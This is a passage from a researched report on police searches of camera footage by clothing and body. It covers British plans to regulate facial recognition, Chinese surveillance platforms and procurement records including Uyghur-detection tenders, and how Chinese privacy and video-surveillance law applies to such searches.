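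The government's stated policy on searches by clothing is ambiguous. The consultation used the phrase "similar technologies" to include object recognition. The response also refers to helping the police adopt "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", and searching street cameras for a jacket is overt surveillance. But neither phrase commits the government to regulating searches by clothing. EconoTimes describes the framework as applying to bodies that use biometric systems, which would exclude a search by jacket alone. The bill's wording will matter more than any of these summaries.

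A new independent body will take over and expand the work of the existing oversight roles. The consultation had proposed merging the functions of Webster's office with those of the Forensic Science Regulator. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new body will advise on standards and scrutinise new technologies. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using one. The government will also consult the body in writing a statutory code of practice for the police, and will write a separate code for businesses.

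Two of the rules the government has promised would affect clothing search differently. The first would require facial recognition to be "intelligence led", so that officers use it only where they believe wanted people could be present. That suits a van checking passers-by against a watchlist, but it gives little guidance on searching recordings when the police already have a picture of the suspect. The second would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race for any technology that law enforcement uses. Taken literally, this would cover appearance search too.

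Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the response to the facial recognition consultation but found that it lacked detail. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code. It also asks how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality, how national standards will emerge, what oversight will involve in practice, how the rules will bind businesses, and whether the new body will have enough money.

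His remaining question, who will judge whether each use of a technology works and is acceptable, is the most important one for appearance search. Police forces have bought the software based on hours saved and a few solved cases, without published error rates from British streets. A regulator with the power to demand error rates before a purchase would do more to change this than a new definition of biometric data would.

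Webster also considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies to the framework later. Clothing search could then be added if the bill leaves it out, but each addition would need time and political attention. Forces would keep signing contracts in the meantime, and West Yorkshire's contract can already run until 2030.

The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament when Webster made his statement. The framework reportedly would not extend to Scotland, so Police Scotland will have to decide under existing law whether to expand its Aberdeen pilot.

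## Use by the Chinese state

The clearest official evidence that Chinese police want to search footage by body is the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局信息化项目用户需求*, a list of requirements for suppliers to a video platform called City Eye. The platform's nine basic video functions include searches for earlier sightings of a face, a body or a vehicle, and "intelligent dynamic tracking" of people. The document uses initials for sensitive words, so "body" appears only as RT. That reading fits because RT comes between portraits and vehicles in lists of things to detect. The document is undated but cites a 2022 standard. It describes what the police wanted to buy, which is weaker evidence than a working system.

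Most other public evidence about China concerns face matching, which is also the main way the police put names to people on camera.

### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

Skynet is the police programme for cameras on roads and in other public places. In 2017 the magazine People's Weekly described it as a national system of 20 million cameras that detects and recognises vehicles and pedestrians, and compared 50,000 of the cameras to 50,000 police officers who never sleep. Liyanage (2025), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, objects that millions of cameras are far less useful without an effective way to monitor their footage in real time.

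Sharp Eyes followed a 2015 policy in which nine Party and government bodies called for public cameras to be networked. According to ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance*, the government aimed to cover all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. Local authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone.

Police are not the only buyers. In 2019 the Haojiang District Housing and Urban-Rural Development Bureau, in the southern city of Shantou, sought cameras for villages, using a fund for improving rural living conditions. In its tender, *濠江区改善乡村人居环境综合建设项目（雪亮工程）* (2019), the bureau said it expected the cameras to help against theft, abduction and fraud, and to improve hygiene and local manners.

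ChinaFile describes a more ambitious plan in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province. In 2019, officials there set out to add 300 facial recognition cameras to a network of more than 1,100 other cameras. They chose everyday places such as restaurants, bus stations, kindergartens and a martial arts gym. A tourist climbing the local mountain could pass ten cameras that could record their face.

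Police platforms collect the results. In Shanghai, 16 district branches send video, pictures and database records to the city's police, who share video with other departments through the Sharp Eyes platform. City Eye must accept data from at least 40,000 places where cameras capture faces and another 40,000 where they capture vehicles. It must also support 10,000 registered users on the main police network and 50,000 on mobile devices.

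### What a record of a person contains

The police make this footage searchable through video structuring, which turns it into database records of people, vehicles and their attributes. The Ministry of Public Security's GA/T 1400 standards set a common format for these records. A catalogue entry for one part, *Video and image information application system for public security* (2017), lists it as recommended, but it may carry more force in practice. Healy (2021), in evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, quotes a supplier who said that companies should treat "recommended" police standards as mandatory.

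*查询GA1400人员信息*, technical documentation from China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud service, lists every field in the format's record of a person, including a code for ethnicity. Some fields describe what a camera might see, such as the style, length and colour of a coat, the colour of an umbrella or scarf, hairstyle, skin colour, build, posture and the number of companions. Others, which would have to come from an officer or another database, include the person's name, nickname, identity number, employer and accent in Chinese, and whether they are a suspected terrorist.

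Some systems leave some fields blank. The Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for Objects Attribute Description of Public Safety Video Analysis* (2024) sets out which fields are required in Shaanxi, a north-western province. The provincial police drafted the specification with several companies, including Dahua and a local unit of SenseTime, and it took effect in October 2024. It has separate records for a whole person and for a face.

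| Field | Person record | Face record |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and hairstyle | Required | Required |
| Age range | Not listed | Required |
| Style and colour of upper and lower clothing | Required | Not listed |
| Whether carrying a bag or umbrella | Required | Not listed |
| Shoes | Optional | Not listed |
| Ethnicity | Not listed | Optional |
| Embedding | Optional | Optional |

The person record in the Shaanxi list has no ethnicity field, but the list supplements the national format, which still has one.

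An officer with such a database could search for a red jacket and a bag on any compliant system, because clothing data is compulsory and the police have standard codes for it. One part of *Information codes for public security industry* (2019) covers only the characteristics of coats. Searching for a jacket and a bag is a search by attribute, like the filters Cumbria's police use. Re-ID instead needs the embedding, which is optional. Embeddings from two suppliers' networks are not normally comparable, because the number at a given position can represent something different in each.

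### How an unnamed person gets a name

If the person in the red jacket walked past a camera in Shanghai, the software would create a record of the body and, if the face were clear enough, one of the face. In Tianyi Cloud's sample record of an automatically captured person, the name, identity number and coat colour are blank, and the field for suspected terrorists contains a 2, the code for "uncertain". The rest of the record is little more than a time, a camera number and two pictures, one of the whole scene and one tall, narrow crop.

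The Shaanxi face record has an optional field for the number of the matching body record. If the system fills it in, a name found by matching the face can also be linked to the picture of the red jacket.

However, the face has to be large enough in the image. City Eye's requirements call for face matching when the eyes are at least ten pixels apart. On a typical 2-megapixel camera covering 30 metres of street, they would be about four pixels apart. To reach ten, the camera could cover only about 12 metres. Stations, ticket gates and shop doors are therefore much better places to identify someone by face than a wide street.

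Next, the system checks whether it already has a file for the face. City Eye's software must group faces by similarity, time and place. It must add a picture to an existing file within three seconds, or open a new file for a stranger within ten. Suppliers call this "one person, one file". Reuters (2022) examined more than 50 public documents and found that dozens of Chinese organisations had bought such software over four years. Henan's police claimed in a tender that the software could file even masked and low-resolution faces "relatively accurately".

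When the face in a file matches a picture in an identity database, all the sightings in that file are linked to a named person. City Eye would send unnamed faces to a national comparison service, which returns a name, an identity card number and a watermarked photograph. Officers must be able to search files covering up to a year.

At this stage the person may still have several files, because Shanghai's districts use software from different suppliers. City Eye has three rules for merging them:

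- If both files already have an identity number, the system merges them when the numbers match.
- If they are unnamed but come from the same algorithm, it compares their average embeddings.
- If they come from different algorithms, it takes a representative picture from each and computes new embeddings with one network.

The two merging machines must together handle 600,000 new unnamed files a day. At that rate they could process one for every Shanghai resident in about six weeks, so the police presumably expect many visitors and duplicates. Wrongly merging two files is more serious than returning a wrong result in a single search, because it leaves one person's movements in another person's file, where officers will find them later.

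The requirements describe files built from faces. They do not explain how the body search adds sightings to these files, or whether it does so automatically. An officer could take a picture already linked to a name, such as one of the person in the red jacket, and search for the same body in footage from cameras that did not capture the face. This would be ordinary re-ID, and it would also return strangers in similar jackets.

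The police can also search for a known person. The ministry computes embeddings from photographs of "key persons", people the police have marked for special attention, and sends the encrypted embeddings to Shanghai. Shanghai compares them with faces from its cameras and reports any matches, and the ministry sends back the identities. Each comparison machine must work with a list of 10 million people and be able to hold up to 30 million.

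For a ten-million-person watchlist, City Eye's requirements allow false alarms for no more than 0.01% of people who are not on it. The system must compare at least 80 million records a day, so if the limit applied to each record, it would allow about 8,000 false alarms a day. The 0.01% figure is a target for suppliers, not a measurement of the system's performance in Shanghai.

### Phones, trains and hotels

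Police can use a phone to identify someone whom they cannot identify by face. ChinaFile found Chinese authorities buying WiFi sniffers, devices that record identifiers from nearby phones. Suppose these devices detect 900 phones at the station, 150 at the bus stop and 700 at the shopping centre when the person in the red jacket passes. Perhaps only three phones appear on all three lists, and further sightings might leave one. The police could then look for records linking the phone to its owner. The method is less reliable with newer phones, which regularly change the identifier they broadcast over WiFi.

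A 2018 police handbook shows how officers could add other records. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes the handbook's screenshots of an application for police in Hunan province. Officers could see a person's hotel stays, train and air journeys, phone contacts and bank records. The handbook also explains how to compute a single identifier from several personal details, so that even someone without a national identity number can have a searchable record.

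NetAskari, a pseudonymous researcher and former journalist in China, later found similar links on an unsecured website. The site was a demonstration version of a platform for police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics. It contained real data, including passport photographs and phone numbers of foreign journalists in Beijing around 2021. Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that the site listed the train carriage and seat in which a person arrived and included photographs from facial recognition gates at ski resorts. NetAskari recognised the movements of acquaintances who had recently skied there.

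The Zhangjiakou platform is stronger evidence than a tender because someone had actually joined these records. However, it was a demonstration, so it does not show how many officers used the platform or how often its alerts were right. The platform used faces and tickets, and there is no sign that it used body matching.

Henan province also planned to track journalists. Reuters' *Chinese province targets journalists, foreign students with planned new surveillance system* (2021) describes a tender for a system that would compile individual files on journalists, international students and other "suspicious people", using 3,000 facial recognition cameras connected to national and regional databases. The tender alone does not show that the system worked.

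### Xuhui district, from tender to street

Police in Xuhui, a central district of Shanghai, wrote specifications for a system to find Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the north-western region of Xinjiang. The public evidence comes mainly from purchasing documents obtained by journalists and IPVM, an American company that researches surveillance equipment.

According to ANI, citing the German outlet Table.Media, the tender documents require software that uses images from 3,700 cameras to recognise where Uyghurs are in the district and whom they meet. The software must alert police in real time and compare faces with a police database to retrieve further information. The police planned to use it in 14 police stations and in detention centres and traffic police offices. The camera total matches IPVM's figures, reported in Verdict, which show the district adding 2,500 facial recognition cameras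 to an existing 1,200.

The police expected to capture 25.9 million faces a day, according to IPVM's *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* (2024). That is about 7,000 per camera, which is plausible for busy streets. The system would store each face with its time and place in one of more than 50 million files in a citywide database. Shanghai has about 25 million residents, so the files must include many visitors, duplicates or both. Officers would be able to filter results by sex, age group and "Uyghur ethnicity", the only ethnicity in the specification.

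The sources differ on whether the system was running. IPVM calls the project "just implemented" and says it verified this from the documents. A month later, Table.Media's *How Shanghai uses AI cameras to monitor and track Uyghurs* (2024) still described authorities as planning to procure such software. The documents are good evidence that Xuhui's police wanted ethnic detection and put it in a specification, but much weaker evidence of what the cameras do now, since there seem to be no published logs, error rates or accounts of officers acting on an alert.

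Even an accurate system would produce many false labels in a district with almost no Uyghurs. If it mislabelled 1% of other people's faces, the 25.9 million daily captures would include about 259,000 wrong labels. According to IPVM, a draft government guideline from 2017 required only 70% accuracy for this kind of detection. If the system mislabelled 30% of these faces, it would produce almost 7.8 million wrong labels a day. The police could not follow up even a small fraction of these, so they would need a high cut-off or a second source of information.

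Tianlin No. 12 Village, a 1980s housing estate in Xuhui, already had a simpler system of facial recognition cameras and motion sensors, installed in late 2016. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet, reported that the system automatically alerts police about non-residents.

None of the accounts of Xuhui describes body re-ID. The police could still follow someone across thousands of cameras using a face file, which links each new picture of the face to the earlier ones. The trail would have gaps wherever the face was hidden or too small to recognise.

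### What Chinese companies sell

The clearest example of a re-ID product from one of the large companies is CloudWalk's, which tracks people by clothing, hairstyle and posture and is meant to supplement facial recognition in public surveillance. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk re-identification technology extends facial biometric tracking with improved accuracy* reports that the company claimed an mAP of 91.14% on Market-1501. CloudWalk also tested the technology on the footage of Duke students. The announcement does not name any police customers.

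Uni-Ubi, a smaller company, sells "Human Re-ID" for following people across cameras. Its page *Beyond Face Recognition* advertises matching by body shape, hairstyle, footwear and gait when the face is hidden or far away. The company claims "extreme adaptability" to changes in light and angle, but the page gives no test results that a buyer could check.

The evidence for Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii is less direct. Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii all used the Duke footage in research, and SenseTime's local unit and Dahua helped write the Shaanxi standard, which allows for body embeddings. This shows research interest and a common data format, but not which police forces, if any, search with those embeddings. The contracts that name these companies mostly describe face matching.

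Military links are also easier to find in research than in procurement. Military academies have worked with the Duke footage, but this does not establish that the Chinese military uses re-ID or that a police product came from military research.

### Ethnicity as a search filter

The five documents behind Table.Media's report came from Shanghai, Chengdu and several places in Zhejiang province, and all required software to identify Uyghurs and send alerts. In *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, IPVM found a dozen police departments deploying the technology, and China's three largest camera makers, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, all offered it.

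Companies have denied involvement in this business or withdrawn from it when journalists reported on it. Dahua denied selling an ethnic recognition function, but documents on its own support site referred to "real-time Uyghur Warnings" for police, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. Hikvision said in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting such software. That December, Chengmai county in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). The contract contradicts Hikvision's account unless the company delivered the equipment without the function.

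IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview had co-written two police standards with fields for ethnicity or skin colour. A sister company explained in a document that "ethnicity" distinguishes Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han, the majority population. Healy describes another standard that includes a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that someone belongs to an ethnic group. He attributes it to Xinjiang, but its number begins with DB4403, the code for Shenzhen in the south-east. If the code is right, the standard is evidence of ethnic classification far outside Xinjiang.

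Police can also combine a camera's label with other data. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* (2023) describes a Hangzhou police project to track Uyghur university students and alert officers to "abnormal behaviors". These included certain purchases, gathering at religious centres and using a VPN, software that can bypass internet censorship. The project did not need re-ID to single out students by ethnicity, but re-ID could extend this kind of surveillance to streets where faces are unclear.

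### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang the police combine cameras with checkpoints, phone checks and questioning on a larger scale than anywhere else in China. Their data platform is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Acharya and colleagues cite reports that security forces use it to monitor 13 million Uyghurs through facial recognition. That is close to the region's entire Turkic Muslim population, so the figure is better read as the number of people within the platform's reach than as the number cameras have recognised.

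Human Rights Watch examined the phone app that officers use with the platform and published its findings in 2019. Officers entered details such as a person's height and the colour of their car. This differs from re-identification, in which software might estimate height to match a person across cameras. The platform also received data from checkpoints, WiFi sniffers and cameras, some with facial recognition. Alerts from the platform led officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity or using a phone registered to someone else.

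A student's experience in 2019 shows how much a checkpoint could depend on an identity card. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* reports that Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from a Muslim minority, scanned her card at a shopping centre and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards took her aside. On other trips outside her police precinct, she had pretended to have forgotten her card and tried to pass as a wealthy Han student. This would not have worked if the cameras had reliably recognised everyone without a card.

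No public document seems to show police in Xinjiang using re-ID to follow people by clothing or build. Its use is plausible, because the common data format makes it possible to record clothing there and suppliers sell the matching software elsewhere in China. The documented system already does great harm without re-ID. The authorities have held at least a million people in camps since about 2017, and a wrong alert in Xinjiang can have far worse consequences than one in a British town centre.

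### Crimes solved and people found

Shanghai's police reported solving every homicide and robbery in the city in 2023, and more than 95% of burglaries and pickpocketing cases. Xinmin Evening News' *小目标”串起千家万户“大平安* (2024) presents these figures as achievements of policing in general. They do not measure what the cameras contributed. Many killers know their victims, and detectives can often find such killers through witnesses or phone records. Comparing similar areas before and after searchable cameras were installed would be much more informative, but no such study of re-ID seems to exist.

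Other official successes are more closely tied to cameras. Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Traffic Violators Identified With Facial Recognition* reports that cameras at the entrances to Qingdao's beer festival led to 49 arrests, and that police in Shenyang caught two suspects one day after a similar system started in the subway. According to OODA Loop, "smart" checkpoints at 123 crossings between Shanghai and neighbouring provinces helped police catch 194 fugitives after September 2017. These cases are plausible because checking faces at a narrow entrance is one of the easier tasks for the technology. But the reports do not give the number of people police stopped by mistake, and the checkpoint total also reflects the use of sensors other than cameras.

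The case for cameras often includes finding missing children and older people with dementia. The Shantou housing bureau promised that village cameras would help against abductions. There seem to be no national figures on how many missing people have been found using cameras, or on how many of those were found through re-ID rather than face matching or an officer watching the recording. Re-ID might be particularly useful for finding a lost child, because the parents can describe what the child wore that morning, though detectors miss children more often than adults.

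### Separate systems and new software

China's cameras do not form a single searchable network. ChinaFile calls the national system an "unfinished patchwork", and later documents support this. Police in the southern port city of Beihai sought a contractor to maintain 15 separate back-end systems for a network of at least 3,560 cameras. Video management, storage and analysis each had two systems, one on the camera network and one on the internal police network. The work also included removing 168 scrapped camera poles.

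Shanghai is rebuilding parts of its system. According to City Eye's requirements, the police had stopped using an older cloud platform, so they needed to redevelop basic services such as face and vehicle search. For security, the city keeps its camera network separate from the police data network. A 2026 upgrade, described in the Shanghai government procurement document *全国公安大数据智能化建设应用基础环境（上海部分）*, would open a one-way video channel between them.

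Local governments continue to add their own systems. In *嘉定区公共安全视频监控建设联网应用（华亭镇地区）*, the Huating Town People's Government in Shanghai's Jiading district asked for a complete local camera network. Separately owned systems can still watch the same person. Chinascope reports that a Shanghai man on a police list told interviewers that three or four cameras from different agencies pointed at his home.

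Inaccurate timestamps and slow uploads cause further problems. Software that relies on travel times can reject a correct match if a camera's clock is wrong. The ministry checks samples from Shanghai's face cameras every month, and capture times must be accurate to within a minute. Important cameras must upload a picture within two hours, and ordinary ones within 24. Such delays are acceptable when officers search for past sightings but too long when they are trying to follow someone live.

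NetAskari says poorly trained staff also weakened the system in the past, because many officers did not enter data properly. He thinks the growth of apps and online services has since made it more effective, and recalls police in Xinjiang and other sensitive areas finding his reporting team surprisingly quickly. He also notes that facial recognition cameras may fail and data may arrive late. However, police who know a journalist's train and hotel can find them even if some cameras fail.

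The notices that ChinaFile analysed include more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) for Sharp Eyes between 2016 and 2020, and some local governments' surveillance purchases equalled half their public security spending for a year. More recently, in *闵行区公安分局情指行一体化中心升级项目*, the Minhang branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau set a ceiling of 23.3 million yuan for upgrading one district's command centre. High costs affect which cameras can recognise faces. When Chongxin county in the north-west sought almost 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple.

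Newer software may make the remaining cameras more useful. The older network sent footage to central data centres, mainly to identify particular people, according to The Decoder's summary of the May 2026 Financial Times investigation. Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras that run vision and language models on the device. These cameras can send alerts when a crowd forms, somebody enters a restricted area or a person on a bridge appears suicidal.

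Operators of the new systems can also type "a woman wearing a red hat" and receive matching footage, according to AI Directory's account of the same investigation. Searching by written description does not require a clear image of a face. Small local governments are also buying upgrades. One tender, from the town of Yaodu in Sichuan province, had a budget of 900,000 yuan.

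## How Chinese law treats public video surveillance

Three national texts govern cameras in Chinese public places, and none of them mentions searching for a person by body or clothing. The oldest is a 2021 law covering all personal data, which Creemers and Webster translate in full in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The second is a regulation on public video systems that the State Council, China's cabinet, brought into force on 1 April 2025. *China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information* (2025) reproduces it with a summary by Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress. The third is a set of measures on facial recognition, issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The measures took effect on 1 June 2025,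 and CSET translates them in *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025).

| | Personal information law | Video regulation | Facial recognition measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies, individuals and state bodies that process personal data | Public bodies and businesses with cameras in public places, their contractors, and state bodies that use the footage | Anyone who processes faces with recognition technology, except for research or training algorithms |
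| Signs at cameras | Required | Required | Required |
| Storage | Shortest time the purpose needs | At least 30 days, then deletion once the purpose is met | On the device, for the shortest time the purpose needs |
| Access | People may see and copy their own data, with exceptions | Operators log who viewed footage and why | Encryption and access controls |
| Purpose in public places | Public security | Public security | Public security |
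| Highest fine for an organisation | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | 20,000 yuan (about $2,760) | None of its own |

The storage rules all give way where another law or State Council regulation sets a different period.

### Cameras, footage and fines

The basic rule is Article 26 of the 2021 law, which allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them. Whoever installs them must follow the relevant state regulations and put up clear signs, and may use the images only for public security unless the person filmed separately agrees to another use. A shopping centre would break this rule if it used its security cameras to learn which shops a woman in a red jacket visited and sold the result to advertisers without her separate consent, even if its software ignored her face.

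The law also binds state bodies, including the police. Under Articles 34 and 35, when they process personal data, they must stay within the powers and procedures set by laws or State Council regulations, do no more than their duties require, and notify the people concerned. They do not have to notify anyone if the law requires secrecy or if notice would impede their work. Under Article 13, they do not need consent when they need the data for a statutory duty.

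The video regulation makes local governments responsible for installing cameras on main roads, squares and bridges, and operators responsible for installing them in places such as shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations. Nobody else may install cameras in these places, and cameras are banned inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms. Operators must register each system with the local police within 30 days of switching it on.

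They must also record who viewed or retrieved footage, what they took and why. These records could help expose misuse of appearance search, but the rule's wording fits people who watch or copy video better than software that scans a month of footage. The regulation defines a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, and unlike the British definition, it does not mention analysis.

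The penalties for unlawful cameras are light. An operator that fails to put up signs is only ordered to do so. An organisation that installs cameras where it has no right to must remove them and delete the footage, and is fined only if it refuses. Cameras in a changing room are confiscated immediately, with a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 yuan.

Leaks and misuse of footage can bring far heavier penalties, because the regulation leaves their punishment to the 2021 law and two others. One of them is the Cybersecurity Law, whose latest version dates from 1 January 2026. The American health institute NIAID provides a machine translation of it.

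The facial recognition measures also require an organisation to assess the risks in advance, and to register with the provincial cyberspace authority once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. If it uses faces to check identity, it must offer another method to anyone who objects. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulators changed their 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the technology excessively. The final text exempts research and algorithm training.

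### Whether the rules cover matching by body

The facial recognition measures do not cover a search by clothing. They define facial information as biometric information about facial features, and facial recognition as technology that uses this information to distinguish people's identities. A filter for red jackets neither uses facial information nor distinguishes identities. It is less clear whether the measures cover re-ID, since the network may use the face to some extent, though hardly at all in footage from a typical street camera. If the police link a face file to a body search, the measures would cover the face match but probably not the further sightings that the body search adds.

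The 2021 law is broader, because Article 26 protects "personal images", which need not be biometric, and the law as a whole covers information about anyone identified or identifiable. An index of passers-by falls under this definition if the operator keeps the original pictures and can trace the people in them. The rule that images may be used only for public security therefore also applies to searches by clothing.

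If the data is also sensitive, Article 28 allows an organisation to process it only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and strict protection. The organisation must also assess the risks and keep its report for three years. Sensitive information includes biometric data, but the law does not define that term, so it is as uncertain as in Britain whether a body embedding counts.

The Chinese list of sensitive information also includes a person's movements, which the British list leaves out. Six sightings across an afternoon amount to a record of movements, though a single sighting at a bus stop hardly does. On this reading, a successful re-ID search produces sensitive information even if it matched the person only by their jacket. An operator could reply that its index contains only separate sightings until somebody searches it, but that reply is weaker if the operator bought the software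 to link them.

### The gait standard

China has had a national standard on gait data, GB/T 41773-2022, since 1 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. In *Research on Standardization of Security of Gait Recognition Data*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain that the gait recognition company Watrix wrote the standard with more than 20 other organisations. Li, Liu and colleagues, who come mainly from Watrix and the police, treat gait as biometric data and acknowledge that organisations over-collect and misuse it. They also warn that more and more organisations can now use ordinary surveillance cameras to identify strangers by gait and track them.

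The standard distinguishes three uses. The first is identifying people, as in remote monitoring or a gait-controlled door. The operator must inform them clearly, encrypt the data, restrict access and delete the data promptly and permanently. The second is analysis that does not identify anyone, such as assessing dancers or patients. The third is scientific experiments, which require written consent. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that non-identifying data could later be used to identify people.

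The standard may also cover some whole-body matching, because it defines a gait sample as a video or image sequence of a person walking, with a note that the sample includes clothing, shoes, hats and carried items. A track of the person in the red jacket would fit that definition if it lasted for a full stride. A single picture would not. The operator could also object that its system extracts colours, not gait. The standard is only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates.

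The draft gait search standard from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation requires video to be stored for at least 90 days and recommends permanent storage for the gait features extracted from it. The city's police proposed the standard and wrote it with Watrix and another company. An officer would search with a video of the suspect and could add clothing, a bag, or a picture of the face or body to the search. The system would then arrange the sightings in time order to show a route.

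Permanent storage is hard to reconcile with the national gait standard, which the draft cites, or with the 2021 law's requirement that data be kept only for the shortest period necessary. Only a law or State Council regulation can override that requirement, so a local technical standard cannot. The argument that the police might need a person's gait data at any time in the future would justify keeping almost any data.

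### A housing compound connected to the police

Suppose a housing compound has sixty cameras at its gates and in its courtyards and lifts. The property company streams the footage to a police platform, where officers can search for "red jacket, black bag".

Article 7 of the video regulation lists streets, shops, stations and other places but does not name housing compounds. The Beijing police's registration notice repeats the list. A compound's shared areas most likely fall under Article 9, which covers other public places and allows only those responsible for security to install cameras. That would include the property company but not a neighbour who wants to watch the courtyard.

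Article 9 also exempts the company from registering the system, logging access and following the 30-day rule, so the regulation gives people less protection outside their homes than in a shopping centre. The 2021 law still requires the company to secure the footage and delete it when it is no longer necessary.

The company may use the footage to investigate a theft, but not to study residents' shopping habits. Its maintenance contractor may not keep a copy to train a re-ID network. The contractor could not rely on the training exemption in the facial recognition measures, because that exemption lifts only the duties in those measures. If the company installs face-scanning gates, it must also offer another way to enter.

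After a robbery, the police might ask for the afternoon's recordings and search them for the suspect's jacket. Article 20 of the video regulation allows state bodies to view and retrieve footage for a legal duty, such as investigating a case. They must follow the procedures in laws or State Council regulations and take no more than they need.

A permanent feed is much harder to fit into Article 20. It gives the police a record of every resident's comings and goings, whether or not anybody has committed a crime. The police could cite local rules, such as a 2011 Shaanxi government rule that made them responsible for coordinating the integration of existing video systems. But a provincial rule is not one of the two kinds of authority that Article 20 requires. Nor is *GB/T 46360-2025* (2025), a recommended technical standard for the police video-sharing network that took effect on 1 May 2026.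 The police would probably reply that preventing crime is itself a legal duty and requires a continuous feed.

Article 23 of the 2021 law normally requires the property company to get separate consent from each person whose data it passes on. To supply the pictures without that consent, the company would have to show that it had a legal duty to do so. Lee and Zhou write in *FRT Regulation in China* that some local governments require hotels to scan guests' faces at check-in and connect to a police database, and can then defend the scans as necessary for a legal duty. A local order to connect the compound's cameras could give the property company a similar justification.

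### What a resident could challenge

Residents challenging surveillance have the best chance of success against their property company. In June 2025 the Dalian newspaper *Bandao Chenbao* reported on a flat owner, Ms Zhang, whose property company had put cameras in the lift lobby and at both ends of her corridor. She worried that they recorded when she left home, who visited and when the flat was empty. The company replied that the building had many tenants and holiday lets, that most owners had agreed, and that the cameras filmed the corridor without pointing at anyone's door.

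Wang Jinhai, a lawyer the paper consulted, thought corridor cameras were lawful in principle but could breach the right to privacy in the Civil Code if they filmed people at their own front doors, for instance receiving visitors or changing their shoes. A resident could then negotiate, complain to the authorities or sue for removal of the camera and compensation for distress. A Dalian court had already ordered a villa owner to remove or redirect a face-recognising door camera that filmed a neighbour's entrance.

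Under the 2021 law, the resident could also ask the company for a copy of their data and sue if it refused. If the resident claimed compensation, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. If the breach affected many residents, public prosecutors could sue on their behalf.

A resident who wanted to challenge the clothing search itself would have to bring the challenge against the police. The resident could complain that the permanent feed exceeded what police duties required, but the police supervise public video systems under the regulation. If the police break the rules, their superiors or another responsible department can order a correction and discipline the officers involved, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

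Lee and Zhou conclude that state bodies face only administrative penalties for breaches of the 2021 law, while companies can also owe compensation. The law's text leaves some room to disagree, because the compensation article applies to those who process personal data and does not exempt state bodies, and another article extends the law to state bodies. A resident could therefore try to sue the police, but would need a court willing to accept the claim and some evidence that a search took place.

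### How far the rules restrain anyone

Some Chinese legal scholars treat the rules as a serious limit on companies. A *People's Daily* report from April 2025 describes a renovation firm whose shop cameras secretly captured customers' faces, so it knew which branches they had visited and how they had bargained. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said that this plainly broke the rule on notice and consent. According to Sixth Tone, Liu Xingliang, a member of an expert committee at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told state media that the video regulation would strengthen privacy.

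The courts have also ruled against companies. Lee and Zhou describe how Guo Bing, another law professor, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had imposed face scans on annual pass holders. The first court found only a breach of contract. In April 2021 a higher court also held the park liable for using Guo's facial data without consent. The state broadcaster and the Supreme People's Court later presented the case as a model. The judges did not accept Guo's broader argument that the park's use of the technology was unlawful in itself.

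Local agencies also face some limits. After an official in Henan misused data from a Covid health app to stop people from withdrawing money from troubled banks, those held responsible received administrative and Communist Party penalties. However, the punishment followed a public outcry and came from within the state.

Lee and Zhou nevertheless call the system "asymmetric". They contrast Guo's success with the experience of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who in 2019 opposed a plan to sort Beijing subway passengers by facial recognition. She argued that the operator had no authority to do this without a public hearing and that the plan treated every passenger as a potential criminal. Her social media account was suspended soon afterwards. The operator delayed the plan for almost two years and then introduced it as a voluntary fast lane, so her objections may have had some effect.

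Lee and Zhou see the main weakness as the term "public security", which has no clear limit and whose scope the government usually decides. They wrote before the 2025 rules, which more clearly require the police to take only the footage they need. The new rules still do not require a judge or any other independent body to approve a search or to check afterwards whether it was necessary. The case that the law restrains companies is therefore much stronger than the case that it restrains the police. Residents may never learn of a clothing search they would want to contest, because the police can withhold that information whenever disclosing it would impede their work.

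## Privacy, protest, discrimination and accountability

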